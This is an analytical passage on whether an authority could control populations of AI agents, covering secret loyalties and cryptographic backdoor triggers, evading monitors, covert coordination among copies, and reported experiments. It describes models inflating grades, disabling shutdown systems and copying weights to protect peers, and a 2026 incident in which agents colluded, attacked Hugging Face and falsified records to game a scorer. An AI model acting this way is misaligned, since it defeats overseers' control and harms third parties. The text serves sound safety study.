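The obvious precaution is to use different minds. If the panel came from five separate lineages, each misled in 5% of cases independently of the others, at least three would be misled together in only about 0.1% of cases. Real lineages might not be so independent, particularly if the same company had trained them all on similar data. If they were different enough, they might also want different things. The enforcers would be less likely to all fail together, but the authority would have created five armed groups that could form alliances against each other or against it.

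### Hidden loyalties

Somebody might also introduce the shared flaw on purpose. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about secret loyalties, hidden objectives that lead an AI system to favour a particular person or group. An engineer with access to the training process could build one in, so that the system served the state faithfully until the engineer needed it. If a government then used the system throughout its army and police, the engineer could take over without having to recruit officers, any of whom might report the plot.

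Tests that catch ordinary disloyalty may miss an enforcer that responds to a secret signal. Suppose an enforcer would betray the authority in one out of every million situations that testers might stage. A million random tests would have a 37% chance of missing all of these situations, and five million would have less than a 1% chance, so a patient authority could find this kind of flaw. But if the enforcer changes sides only when it receives a secret phrase of 20 random letters, trying every possible phrase at a billion guesses a second would take hundreds of billions of years.

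*AGI and Lock-in* describes a trigger of this kind based on prime numbers. Multiplying two huge primes is easy, but finding them from their product alone can be impossible in practice. An agent could behave well until it saw two primes that produce a certain product, which it could easily check. Whoever had chosen the primes would know them, but the testers would have no way to produce them.

The paper suggests supervising an agent whenever it receives an input that testers could not have generated, or looking inside its mind for the hidden intention. Supervision would help only if the supervisors were not copies with the same secret loyalty. Inspection looks more promising, because a loyalty that doesn't affect behaviour until it is triggered must still be represented somewhere in the software. Transparency tools are therefore even more important for controlling enforcers than for watching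 the governed. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also propose auditing AI systems for secret loyalties before deployment. That is the best time, because later generations of AI might inherit the loyalty from the systems that helped to build them.

### Loyal enforcers and able ones

Rulers faced a version of this problem long before computers, because a capable subordinate is also a capable rival. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* credits Egorov and Sonin with the first formal model of the choice between loyal and competent subordinates. In their model, the danger to the dictator comes from an outsider. *A Relational Theory of Autocracy*, by Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja, instead assumes that the subordinate can seize power himself, which fits a digital police force better.

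The newer model produces three kinds of regime. A ruler who doubts that he could win a struggle for power may appoint no deputy. Idi Amin had no regular right-hand man in eight years of rule and often served as his own minister of defence. Most rulers choose someone of middling ability, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. Very able rulers can risk appointing very able deputies. Kemal Atatürk relied for years on İsmet İnönü, who eventually succeeded him.

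Rulers are also more likely to go without a deputy when power brings large rewards. A singleton would offer the largest reward ever, so if the model is right, a human ruler of the world would be reluctant to share real power with any capable person. He would then find loyal software extremely attractive and depend on it heavily.

A world ruler might try to manage with loyal but mediocre enforcers. Mattingly says authoritarian leaders must choose between loyal officers, who protect them from rivals and revolts at home, and competent officers, who protect the country from foreign enemies. Competence matters at home too, even though a lack of foreign enemies would seem to let a world ruler choose loyalty every time. Paine, in *Crafting the Dictator's Military*, notes that some dictators prefer professional armies because they are more efficient at repressing threats from outside the regime.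 In his model, an army can defend the dictator, stage a coup, or let the outsiders take over. Mediocre enforcers might choose to defend the ruler and still be unable to stop a population of fast and inventive digital agents.

Digital agents could remove the dilemma if a designer can combine any goal with any level of ability. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention this as one of the conditions under which the world's values might become stable without much effort, but Hanson suspects that extreme loyalty reduces mental agility. Even if any combination is possible, the authority has to verify an enforcer's loyalty, which gets harder as the enforcer gets cleverer. It might therefore have to choose between having able enforcers and being able to check their loyalty.

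### Who controls the saved states?

Frequent resets protect an authority against gradual changes in its enforcers' loyalty, but they give great power to whoever controls the master file from which the enforcers are restored. Suppose the authority replaces a billion police officers every day with copies of one master file. An intruder who altered the file at midnight would command the whole force by the following midnight. Without resets, the intruder would have to corrupt the officers one machine at a time, and some officers would probably notice.

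Storing copies of the file in many places would guard against accidents and crude tampering, because computers could compare the copies and reject any that differed. It would not guard against an official entitled to change them all. Somebody would need that power, because the authority would sooner or later need to fix a flaw in the original mind or teach it something new.

The authority could divide the power among several people or agents. Suppose five officials each hold a key and each has a one-in-ten chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. If any one key can change the file, there is a 41% chance that at least one corrupt official can change it alone. If a change takes three keys, the chance that at least three officials are corrupt is about 0.9%. Requiring all five keys would reduce the chance of a corrupt change to one in 100,000, but there would be a 41% chance that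 at least one corrupt official could block a necessary repair.

The calculation again depends on the officials deciding independently, but five officials who meet every week can influence each other's decisions. Each of Shulman's treaty inspectors can separately alert the outside world if the others break the rules. Their messages are short and public, which leaves little room for secret codes. Key-holders could work under similar precautions, with a delay before any change takes effect so that others can examine it.

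But someone outside the room has to respond to the alarm. If three of the five officials changed the file despite the alarm, the other two could ask the police for help only until the next reset.

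## Could the governed agents combine against the authority?

Even perfectly loyal enforcers might not save an authority whose subjects all revolted at once. A penalty deters an agent only if the agent sees a high enough risk of suffering it, and that risk falls as more agents revolt. The agent in the earlier example gains 10 from an offence and loses 100 if punished, so any risk above 10% deters it. Suppose the enforcers can punish 1,000 rebels before the revolt succeeds or fails. If 5,000 such agents revolt, each faces a 20% risk and would do better not to revolt. If 20,000 revolt, each faces a 5% risk and gains on average. Surveillance doesn't solve this problem, because the enforcers could still punish only 1,000 rebels even if they identified them all.

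A shortage of officers and cells limits how many people human police can punish. The owner of the servers that run the agents might be able to delete a million of them with one command, so the limit on punishing agents would more likely be economic. If the rebels did most of the work, deleting them all would ruin the authority too, so a large enough revolt would be safe from punishment.

### Why agents who want a revolt may not start one

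An agent can hope for a revolt and still leave the risk to others. If the rebels win, everyone gets a better government, including agents who didn't join. Suppose an agent values freedom at 1,000 and has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome by joining. Its expected benefit from joining is 0.001. If joining also carries a 1% chance of a penalty of 100, the expected penalty is 1, a thousand times the expected benefit. This is the free-rider problem, and it can stop a revolt that every agent would welcome. Agents who care only about themselves will join only if rebels get something that bystanders don't, such as a post in the new government.

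Even agents with enough to gain may wait for others to move first. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) describes each person by a threshold, the proportion of the group they would have to see join a riot before joining themselves. Its example is a square with 100 people, whose thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which leads the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

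Now replace the person whose threshold is 1 with somebody whose threshold is 2. The first person breaks a window as before, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. In symbols, if r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or less, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r.

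Small differences could determine whether digital agents revolt or stay quiet, so a quiet population may be one agent away from a general uprising. An authority might exploit this by showing saved copies of each agent staged uprisings of different sizes and recording when each copy joins. In Granovetter's crowd, it would then only have to reset or remove the agent with threshold 1, which joins once one other agent has.

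That precaution would be less reliable if agents sometimes acted on impulse. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each simulated agent a small chance of joining before the crowd had reached its threshold, or of failing to join afterwards. The chance of joining is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where T is the agent's threshold, L is the percentage already taking part, and a larger *m* means less randomness. With *m* at 0.2, one of the values they used, an agent that would normally wait for 20% of the group has about a 1.8% chance of acting when nobody else has. In a group of 100 such agents, there is an 84% chance that at least one will start at any given step. Macy and Evtushenko found that this randomness can carry a revolt across gaps that would have stopped it in Granovetter's version, and can start one in a group with no natural instigators.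 The effects were much stronger in larger groups, which is bad news for a ruler of billions.

But their model has no police, so agents who act too early can change their minds and go home without being arrested. An authority that removed each early rebel before the others noticed would keep L close to zero, and the few impulsive agents would never add up to a crowd.

People also hide their thresholds from each other. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification, and Macy and Evtushenko list it among the explanations for why the Iranian revolution and the Soviet collapse surprised observers. If everybody praises the government in public, each opponent thinks few others share her view. If a digital authority could read its subjects' minds, but they could read only each other's public statements, it would know how unpopular it was and they wouldn't.

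### How doubt can protect a weak ruler

To revolt together, agents need to know that they agree. Suppose every agent discovers a fault in the punishment system, but each thinks it is the only one who knows, so none of them acts. If a notice about the fault then appears on every screen at once, the fault becomes *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows about it, knows that the others know, and so on. All the agents learn from the notice is that the others know too. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, use this point to explain why financial markets seem to overreact when a central banker states the obvious. Traders care how other traders will react, and a public statement lets each of them know what the rest have heard.

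The effect of small doubts is surprisingly large. In an example that Morris and Shin take from Carlsson and van Damme, many people decide whether to put money into a risky project. Someone who stays out gets 0, and someone who joins gets

θ − 1 + l

where θ measures how good conditions are and *l* is the proportion of the others who join. If θ is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1, the theory can't predict what will happen. Joining is best if everyone else joins, and staying out is best if everyone else stays out.

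Suppose that each person has only a private estimate of θ, which may be slightly wrong. However small the errors are, only one outcome remains, in which people join if their estimate is above ½ and stay out if it is below. Someone whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off thinks the others are equally likely to be above or below it, so she expects half of them to join. Her expected payoff is θ − 1 + ½, which is zero when θ is ½.

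The same reasoning gives a rule for revolts. Let *s* be the share of the governed who must revolt for the authority to fall. An agent gains B by joining a revolt that succeeds and loses L by joining one that fails. Morris and Shin show that in games of this kind the agent at the cut-off should treat every level of turnout as equally likely. The chance that turnout reaches *s* is then 1 − s, and the agent joins if (1 − s)B is more than sL. The authority therefore falls only if

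s < B / (B + L)

If a rebel would lose nine times as much from a failed revolt as it would gain from a successful one, the authority is safe as long as overthrowing it takes more than 10% of its subjects. So an authority that a fifth of the population could overthrow would survive, even if all of them wanted it gone.

A ruler would like his subjects to overestimate *s*, and one who controlled everything they saw could fake loyal crowds and victorious battles. But subjects who knew this would discount what they saw, and might take a very impressive display as a sign of weakness. The authority might be safer keeping them uncertain about each other.

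### What copies can do that strangers can't

Copies may care about each other enough to overcome the free-rider problem. If the agent whose participation was worth only 0.001 to itself belongs to a lineage of 10,000 copies, and values each copy's freedom as much as its own, the freedom at stake is worth 10 million to it. A one-in-a-million chance of securing that freedom is then worth 10, well above the loss of 1 from taking part. (The calculation would change if the agent also counted the risks its copies would run, but each copy decides only about its own risk.) Shulman lists political action among the things a superorganism could coordinate without a legal system to enforce its agreements.

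But governed copies who had lived apart for years might care about each other no more than cousins do, and Hanson's doubts about shared values apply to rebels as much as to police.

Copies that reason alike might be able to combine against the authority without caring about each other. An agent that has just split from its copy can predict the copy's decision by making its own. If a million of them face the same choice with the same information, either nearly all will revolt or nearly none will. Whether this helps them depends on how they reason. An agent that counts only the effects its choice causes will conclude that it can't change what its copies do, so it should let them take the risk. An agent that treats its choice as settling what they all do will compare a world in which everyone revolts with one in which nobody does. Philosophers disagree about which way of reasoning is right.

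A population with few lineages is unusually hard to judge from outside. Macy and Evtushenko imagine a group in which everybody has a threshold of one, meaning that each member will act once one other has. All of them are eager to act, but none will go first. A million identical agents could be in that position and look perfectly obedient. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance per day of acting alone, there would be a 63% chance each day that at least one would start, and the rest would join once they saw it. An authority that wanted warning of a revolt should perhaps prefer a population with many different thresholds, where small disturbances come before large ones.

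Copies might also lack the doubts that protect the authority in Morris and Shin's model. The unique outcome there depends on private estimates with errors that differ between agents. If all the copies saw the same evidence and made the same mistakes, each would know what the others believed, which would come close to restoring common knowledge. An authority with an *s* of 20% would then lose the guarantee it had when rebels stood to lose nine times what they could gain. A revolt would be possible but not certain, since no one revolting would still be an equilibrium.

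Similarity also helps the authority, because it could stage a crisis for one copy and learn what the others would probably do. These tests would become less accurate as the copies diverged, but so would the copies' predictions of one another.

### Agents that can read each other's code

Unrelated agents might also be able to trust each other if each could inspect how the other would decide. Suppose two rebel lineages are plotting together, and each could inform on the other to the authority for a reward. Each gets *a* if both stay silent and *d* if both inform. If only one informs, it gets *c* and its partner gets *b*, where c > a > d > b. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, each lineage does better by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and get *d* instead of the *a* they would have got by staying silent.

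In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considered players who let computer programs decide for them, where each program can read the other. Each player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both submit this program, they cooperate. If one submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most the lower payoff for mutual defection. Neither player can do better by changing only their own program, so Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium.

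He also extended the idea to any number of players, which makes it more relevant to revolts. Everyone submits the same program, which contains a plan for all of them and a list of punishments. The program compares each of the other programs with itself. If it finds that one player has deviated, it helps hold that player to the lowest payoff the others can force on them. The players can therefore sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least that lowest payoff. An agreement to revolt could include a penalty for any agent that backed out, so agents would no longer gain by free riding.

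Requiring identical code makes such agreements brittle, since one extra space can break them. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) removed this requirement by having programs decide whether to cooperate based on what they can prove about each other. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains the approach with a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

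Two FairBots cooperate, instead of waiting for each other forever, because of a result called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement would make that statement true, then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. A proof of it would make each of them cooperate, so by the theorem such a proof exists and both can find it. A program that always betrays can't exploit a FairBot, because there is no proof that the program will cooperate.

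These results show that mutual trust is possible in principle, but not that agents would achieve it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the same game. Plotters would still have to settle on a program, and Tennenholtz's result allows for obedience as well as revolt. His program also punishes only the first deviator it comes to, so if two agents informed on the plot, one of them would go unpunished.

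Even simple programs have been hard to read in practice. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), entrants in a 2013 tournament received their opponents' source code, but analysing it was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. An agent built from a neural network would be much harder to read. According to the paper, strategies with similar conditions for cooperating should recognise each other even when they are not identical. That could help agents who can state their strategies plainly and prove that they will follow them, but an informer could state the same strategy without intending to follow it.

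The most serious obstacle for rebels is that Tennenholtz's players rely on a computer that shows each program the other's true code and then runs both as written. Governed agents would have to use the authority's computers. The authority could show a rebel false code, change a program after another agent had inspected it, or forbid agents to read each other's code. Program equilibrium would be much more useful to rebels with their own hidden hardware, but an authority's enforcers could also use it.

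### Stopping a revolt before it spreads

Fast agents would give the authority less time to react. If Granovetter's 100 people each took a minute to notice the one before, the riot would take 100 minutes to reach everybody. Among agents running a thousand times faster, it would take six seconds. But the authority could stop the revolt partway by pausing every suspect server at once, and the enforcers could then take as long as they wanted to investigate. The economy would lose whatever those servers would have produced during the pause, so rebels might try to provoke false alarms until the authority became reluctant to use it. The authority would also need a pause mechanism that the rebels couldn't disable first.

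Restricting messages works at an earlier stage, by keeping potential rebels apart. Public messages like those of Shulman's treaty inspectors would be a mistake here, because a message everybody can see creates common knowledge. The authority would do better to let its watchers read every message while each agent sees only its own, and to break up large audiences.

Agents could sometimes coordinate without sending anything suspicious. They could hide messages in ordinary work, and close copies might need only an event that all of them witness. For example, a million copies could act together after a power cut if they all thought of using it as the signal. Watchers would have no message to intercept, but they could still notice the first unusual actions. They could also show different agents different versions of events, but an economy would not function well if its agents couldn't agree about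 what had happened.

Resets would also break up a conspiracy, because the plotters would forget whom they had learned to trust and what they had promised. Only the authority would learn from each attempt, because it would keep its records of the plot. But it would lose any useful skills the agents had picked up before the reset.

### False invitations

A cheaper method is to make every invitation to revolt look as if it might be a trap. The authority sends out informers who pose as rebels, and punishes whoever agrees to join. Let *q* be the share of all invitations that are traps. If every real revolt succeeds, accepting an invitation brings an agent, on average,

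(1 − q)B − qL

which is above zero only when

q < B / (B + L)

This expression also determined whether a revolt would start under private doubt. In both cases an agent weighs a possible gain of B against a possible loss of L, and the chance of loss it will accept depends only on the ratio of B to L.

| Loss from a trap, compared with the gain from a real revolt | Share of traps above which joining doesn't pay |
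|---|---|
| One tenth as large | 91% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times as large | 10% |
| 99 times as large | 1% |

When the loss is nine times the gain, traps need to make up only a little over 10% of invitations. If genuine rebels sent 1,000 invitations a day, 112 false ones would be enough, whether the population was a million or a billion. Unlike surveillance, this defence doesn't need more resources with every extra agent. The calculation also favours the rebels by assuming that real revolts always succeed. If they succeeded only 90% of the time, joining wouldn't pay at this ratio even without traps.

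Traps also endanger recruiters, because agents who know that an invitation may be a test are safest reporting it. If a rebel needs 20 recruits and each agent it approaches has a 10% chance of reporting it, the rebel has only about a 12% chance of approaching all 20 without being reported. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests such tests for an institution's own AI systems, including simulations in which the system sees suspicious behaviour it ought to report. The paper also suggests testing high-stakes situations much more often than low-stakes ones, and an invitation to overthrow the government would be among the highest-stakes.

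Human conspirators sometimes ask a newcomer to prove himself by doing something that no police informer would be allowed to do. Such proof would be less convincing among digital agents. If a supposed rebel destroyed a government server to prove its sincerity, the agent it was trying to recruit would have to wonder whether the authority had simulated the whole event.

The method breaks down in the first row of the table, where traps would have to make up more than nine-tenths of invitations to deter an agent with a recent backup and little else to lose. Traps also can't deter copies that each think of the same plan and begin a revolt without an invitation. An authority that constantly tempted agents would turn some harmless grumblers into offenders, and might then have to punish useful workers for plots it had invented.

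### Could loyal agents simply outnumber the rest?

*AGI and Lock-in* answers more directly by considering a "dominant institution" that has uncontested military and economic dominance, can make any number of agents that reliably share its goals, and tries to keep power for as long as it can. Such an institution could give every essential job to loyal agents, from commanding the army to producing energy. The rest of the population couldn't bring it down by striking, because it wouldn't depend on their work. Instead, they would have to do something actively harmful, and loyal agents could outnumber and watch them.

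Rebels would also need more than a local victory. According to the paper, the institution could keep copies of everything important across the world, so it could rebuild even after losing a data centre or a whole continent. To succeed, a revolt would need either enough strength to hold out against the institution's forces or enough destructive power to wipe out all the copies. Digital agents could act worldwide at once more easily than people could, but they would still have to reach machines that the authority might keep disconnected from every network.

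In the earlier model, this means that *s* is greater than 1, so the authority would survive even if every governed agent revolted on the same day. Common knowledge, identical copies and readable code would make no difference, because the rebels could not win at any level of turnout. This is the strongest position an authority could be in, and if it ever got there, the objection from collective revolt would fail.

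The paper explicitly assumes an institution that already has uncontested dominance and examines whether it could keep it, so the argument doesn't show that any authority would become dominant. This assumption is harder to satisfy with a population of digital agents than with humans, because the governed would include AI workers with goals of their own.

Copying also makes a peacetime count of agents a poor guide to the outcome of a conflict, which depends on who controls the hardware when the fighting starts. Suppose loyal agents run on 40% of the world's computing power and governed agents on 60%. If the governed agents could copy themselves freely, they could field three agents for every two loyal ones, whatever the starting numbers. But if the authority controlled the power supply to the governed agents' hardware, it could shut them all down.

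An authority would first have to gain uncontested control of the hardware. A new government that still needed its subjects' labour, and shared its data centres with companies and rival states, might have an *s* well below 1. It would be vulnerable while it was replacing its workers with loyal agents, and the workers would have good reason to act before it finished. They might still fail to act, for the same reasons that discontented people often don't revolt, and they might take so long to agree on when to act that they missed their chance.

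*AGI and Lock-in* points out that an institution with no use for the rest of the population could in principle replace all of them with loyal agents, though it considers this far more than stability would require. An authority that wanted its subjects' work, or existed to give them good lives, would have a reason to keep them. They would also have some bargaining power, since the authority would lose something it valued by deleting them.

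### Would the rebels become the next authority?

A successful revolt could replace one authority with another of the same kind. The rebels would capture the servers, the surveillance system and the files used to restore the old enforcers, and with these they could govern as thoroughly as the last ruler had. The rebels most likely to win would be superorganisms, the same kind of group that Shulman wants to use as police, so they could take over the old government's work within hours.

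A broad coalition would be less likely to become a single authority immediately, because its members would want different things. But each member would worry that another might seize the surveillance system, and could protect itself by trying to seize it first. Destroying the system would leave nothing to seize, though the members would need to be sure that nobody had kept a copy. If they couldn't agree, they might fight over the servers or divide them into separate states.

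Before joining a revolt, potential rebels would consider how the new rulers might behave. If B is the gain from replacing the authority with something better, and there is an even chance that the new rulers will be just as bad as the old ones, the expected gain from a successful revolt is half of B. For an agent that would lose nine times B if caught in a trap, this lowers the share of traps needed to deter it from 10% to about 5%. An authority could therefore protect itself by persuading its subjects that any successor would be no improvement, and rebels who wanted a large following would need a believable way to promise that they would rule differently.

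## What have experiments and incidents with AI agents shown?

Nobody has run an experiment with a single authority in charge of a population of digital agents, but researchers have tested parts of that arrangement on agents built from language models. They have fined AI sellers for dividing up a market, and have asked models to do work that would get another AI system shut down. One large, unplanned case occurred in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from each other found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company.

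### Written bans and enforced penalties

Firms that secretly agree to limit their output face a Prisoner's Dilemma, as conspirators do. Economists often study this with a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms each pay 10 to make a unit, and the price is 130 minus their combined output. If they compete, each makes 40 units and earns 1,600. If they agree to make 30 each, each earns 1,800. But a firm that secretly makes 45 while its partner keeps to 30 earns 2,025 and leaves the partner with 1,350.

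Language models can divide a market between them without discussing it. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 ran two firms that could both sell the same two goods. Over repeated rounds, each firm withdrew from the good that its rival could make more cheaply. The agents exchanged no messages, so an overseer monitoring their communications would not have detected the arrangement.

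*Institutional AI* (2026) compared three sets of rules in a Cournot market. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects*, the sellers were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. The first set had no rule against collusion, the second added a written ban to the agents' instructions, and the third used a system outside the agents to enforce the rules with fines. The study did 90 runs under each set and graded the collusion in each run by tier, with higher tiers for worse collusion.

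| Rules | Runs in the severe tier | Share | Median tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 45 of 90 | 50.0% | 3.5 |
| Written ban only | 40 of 90 | 44.4% | 3 |
| Enforced penalties | 5 of 90 | 5.6% | 2 |

The small improvement under the written ban could easily be due to chance. If the ban had no effect and the runs were independent, a difference at least that large would still appear nearly half the time. The enforced penalties cut severe collusion by almost 90%. Both results fit deterrence theory.

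The remaining 5.6% would still leave an authority with 56,000 severe conspiracies in a million such markets. The game made enforcement easy, because a firm in a Cournot market chooses only how much to sell, so it can't bribe the enforcer or attack the machine that issues the fines. The short game also gave agents little time to look for a weakness in the rules.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* reports that mixing different models in a market does not reliably disrupt collusion, and that pairs of the same model don't collude more strongly by becoming more alike. If this also holds outside markets, an authority that drew its police from several model lineages could not rely on their differences to stop them conspiring. Similarity may still affect whom agents choose to work with. The paper cites Papachristou and Yuan (2025), who found that language models forming networks preferred to link to models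 like themselves.

Results from public-goods games are more encouraging for a ruler. In such a game, for example, four players start with 20 units each, and an organiser doubles whatever they put into a common pool and divides it equally among them. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 40. A player who free-rides, keeping all 20 while the others contribute everything, ends up with 50. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) had language-model agents play a game of this kind in which they could choose an institution with punishments. It found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, became free-riders. Potential rebels who behaved this way would leave the revolt to each other, though enforcers would likewise leave the dangerous work to each other.

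### Would a model help to shut down its peer?

An enforcer has to be willing to punish. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested something close to this by giving eight models routine work that would lead to the shutdown of another AI agent. In one scenario, the model had to grade a year of financial results. The figures showed steady losses, so the company's guidelines required a C, and a C meant that the other agent would be shut down. In another, the model had access to the file that switched the shutdown system on and off. In a third, it moved files from a server that was about to close, under instructions that meant leaving the other agent's weights behind. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so losing them is the equivalent of deletion.)

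All eight models protected the other agent in some of the tests, at rates of up to 99%, although nobody had told them to. They had learned only how well they and the other agent had worked together in the past, summarised as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. To protect it, they inflated its grades, disabled the shutdown system, or copied its weights to another server. Some followed the rules only when they were told that someone was monitoring them. The models protected cooperative peers more often, but they also protected uncooperative ones.

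The exact rates are uncertain. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, repeated the main tests on five of the models and found the same trend in most scenarios. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. The original team also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with an unchanged set-up. The replication suggests that Google may have changed the model in the meantime.

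The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad review. Four models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI agent, so solidarity among AI systems is an unlikely explanation. An authority that used models like these as enforcers might find them reluctant to punish subjects of any kind. Having them reason more would not reliably fix this, since more reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective but GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so.

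Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes refused the task openly because they considered the shutdown unethical. An authority could replace an enforcer that refused, but an enforcer that quietly falsified its reports would do more damage, especially if it behaved well when checked. However, these were staged tests of models that nobody had selected as police. Shulman's authority would search for a mind that passed such tests before copying it.

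### How 1,200 agents organised themselves

The July 2026 incident involved far more agents than any of these experiments. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI agent can break into a program through a specified security flaw. Some had large enough budgets to run for days. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

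These agents were near-copies of one another. About 95% ran on a single internal research model, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents with the same task recognised each other as exact duplicates and formed teams. They often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own, perhaps because the sender and the reader were the same or similar models doing similar work. If so, near-copies may need fewer words to coordinate than dissimilar agents do, which would leave less for a watcher to intercept.

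Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. When the agent that started the board was running low on budget, it handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and far more budget left. The newcomer began assigning work to others. During its active periods, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from the newcomer, either directly or through others.

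The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. An owner could tell others to hold off, and peers could veto a plan. The rules worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did.

Some agents took part in experiments that might help the other agents but were likely to make them fail their own tasks. These volunteers had often concluded that they had little to lose, though their choice looks like the self-sacrifice Shulman expects from a superorganism. Recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets or believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One volunteer with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Another agent dropped its own experiment because it judged the risk of failing its task too high.

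For most of this time, agents on the board could not prove who had written a message. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and caused others to act on the message. The agents then began signing messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day 19 of them had posted 429 signed messages. Signatures could show that two messages came from the same sender, but nothing showed who that sender was. An authority trying to infiltrate a board like this could have posted as a new agent, signed its messages and been trusted as much as any other newcomer.

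### Why they joined the attack

Attacking Hugging Face was a way to cheat on the test. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and many hoped to learn how it worked by searching Hugging Face's systems. The investigators had AI analysts tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent.

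| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

The analysts judged that about 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and that about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

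The agents were pursuing the score OpenAI had set for them, not revolting against OpenAI. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from humans. A ruler may still worry that hundreds of agents can break rules together without any grievance or wish for power. But we can infer little from the incident about how many would have joined an attempt to overthrow someone. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have been willing to do anything more harmful.

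The threat of a penalty did not produce obedience. The instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw and claimed that they would fail if they did anything else. The agents believed that a scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify anyone who had cheated. They put a great deal of effort into making cheating look legitimate, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained small-scale falsification of records. The sellers in *Institutional AI* had no way to falsify their records. An authority that relied on automated punishment would have to expect its subjects to falsify evidence as well as break the law.

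OpenAI's version of the test did not check for cheating in the way the agents feared. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to generate answers the scorer would accept, and they could have passed by submitting them. So the attack resulted largely from a false belief shared by hundreds of near-copies. This was a correlated failure, and discussion among the agents did not correct it.

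Free-riding, which *Corrupted by Reasoning* found in reasoning models, was hard to find here. Agents usually shared discoveries even when doing so didn't clearly help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no agent that worked only on its own task and left the general work to others. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that these agents had been trained to collaborate in some circumstances, which might explain the difference. Agents that couldn't complete their own tasks also gave up little by sharing, whereas players in a public-goods game give something up with every contribution.

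The rise in participation resembled the riots in Granovetter's model, in which each person joins once enough others have. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them confirmed that part of the attack worked, and participation then climbed above 90%. Agents that arrived during this period joined very quickly. But the later ones saw both a large crowd and proof that the attack could succeed, so nobody can tell which persuaded them. Some gave the crowd as a reason. One recognised that the attack went beyond what its instructions allowed, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

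### The agents that stayed out

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it, which leaves at most 53 that stayed out. Across all 1,200 agents on the board, about 500 never joined, but most of them had probably stopped running or hadn't yet arrived, since the 700 that did join were the vast majority of those using the board at the time. The 500 are therefore not good evidence of restraint.

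The investigators found one clear refusal, by an agent that concluded another was probably using a Hugging Face account for malicious purposes and decided to avoid the activity. A second agent kept attacking but, because of the ethical risk, decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. In another case, an agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. A peer vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. Ethical objections could therefore change what these agents did, but rarely did. The other agents that didn't take part may have disapproved, or may have been busy with something else.

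No agent is known to have told a human, and a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone but didn't look for one. A few treated the message board as the proper authority and reported problems there.

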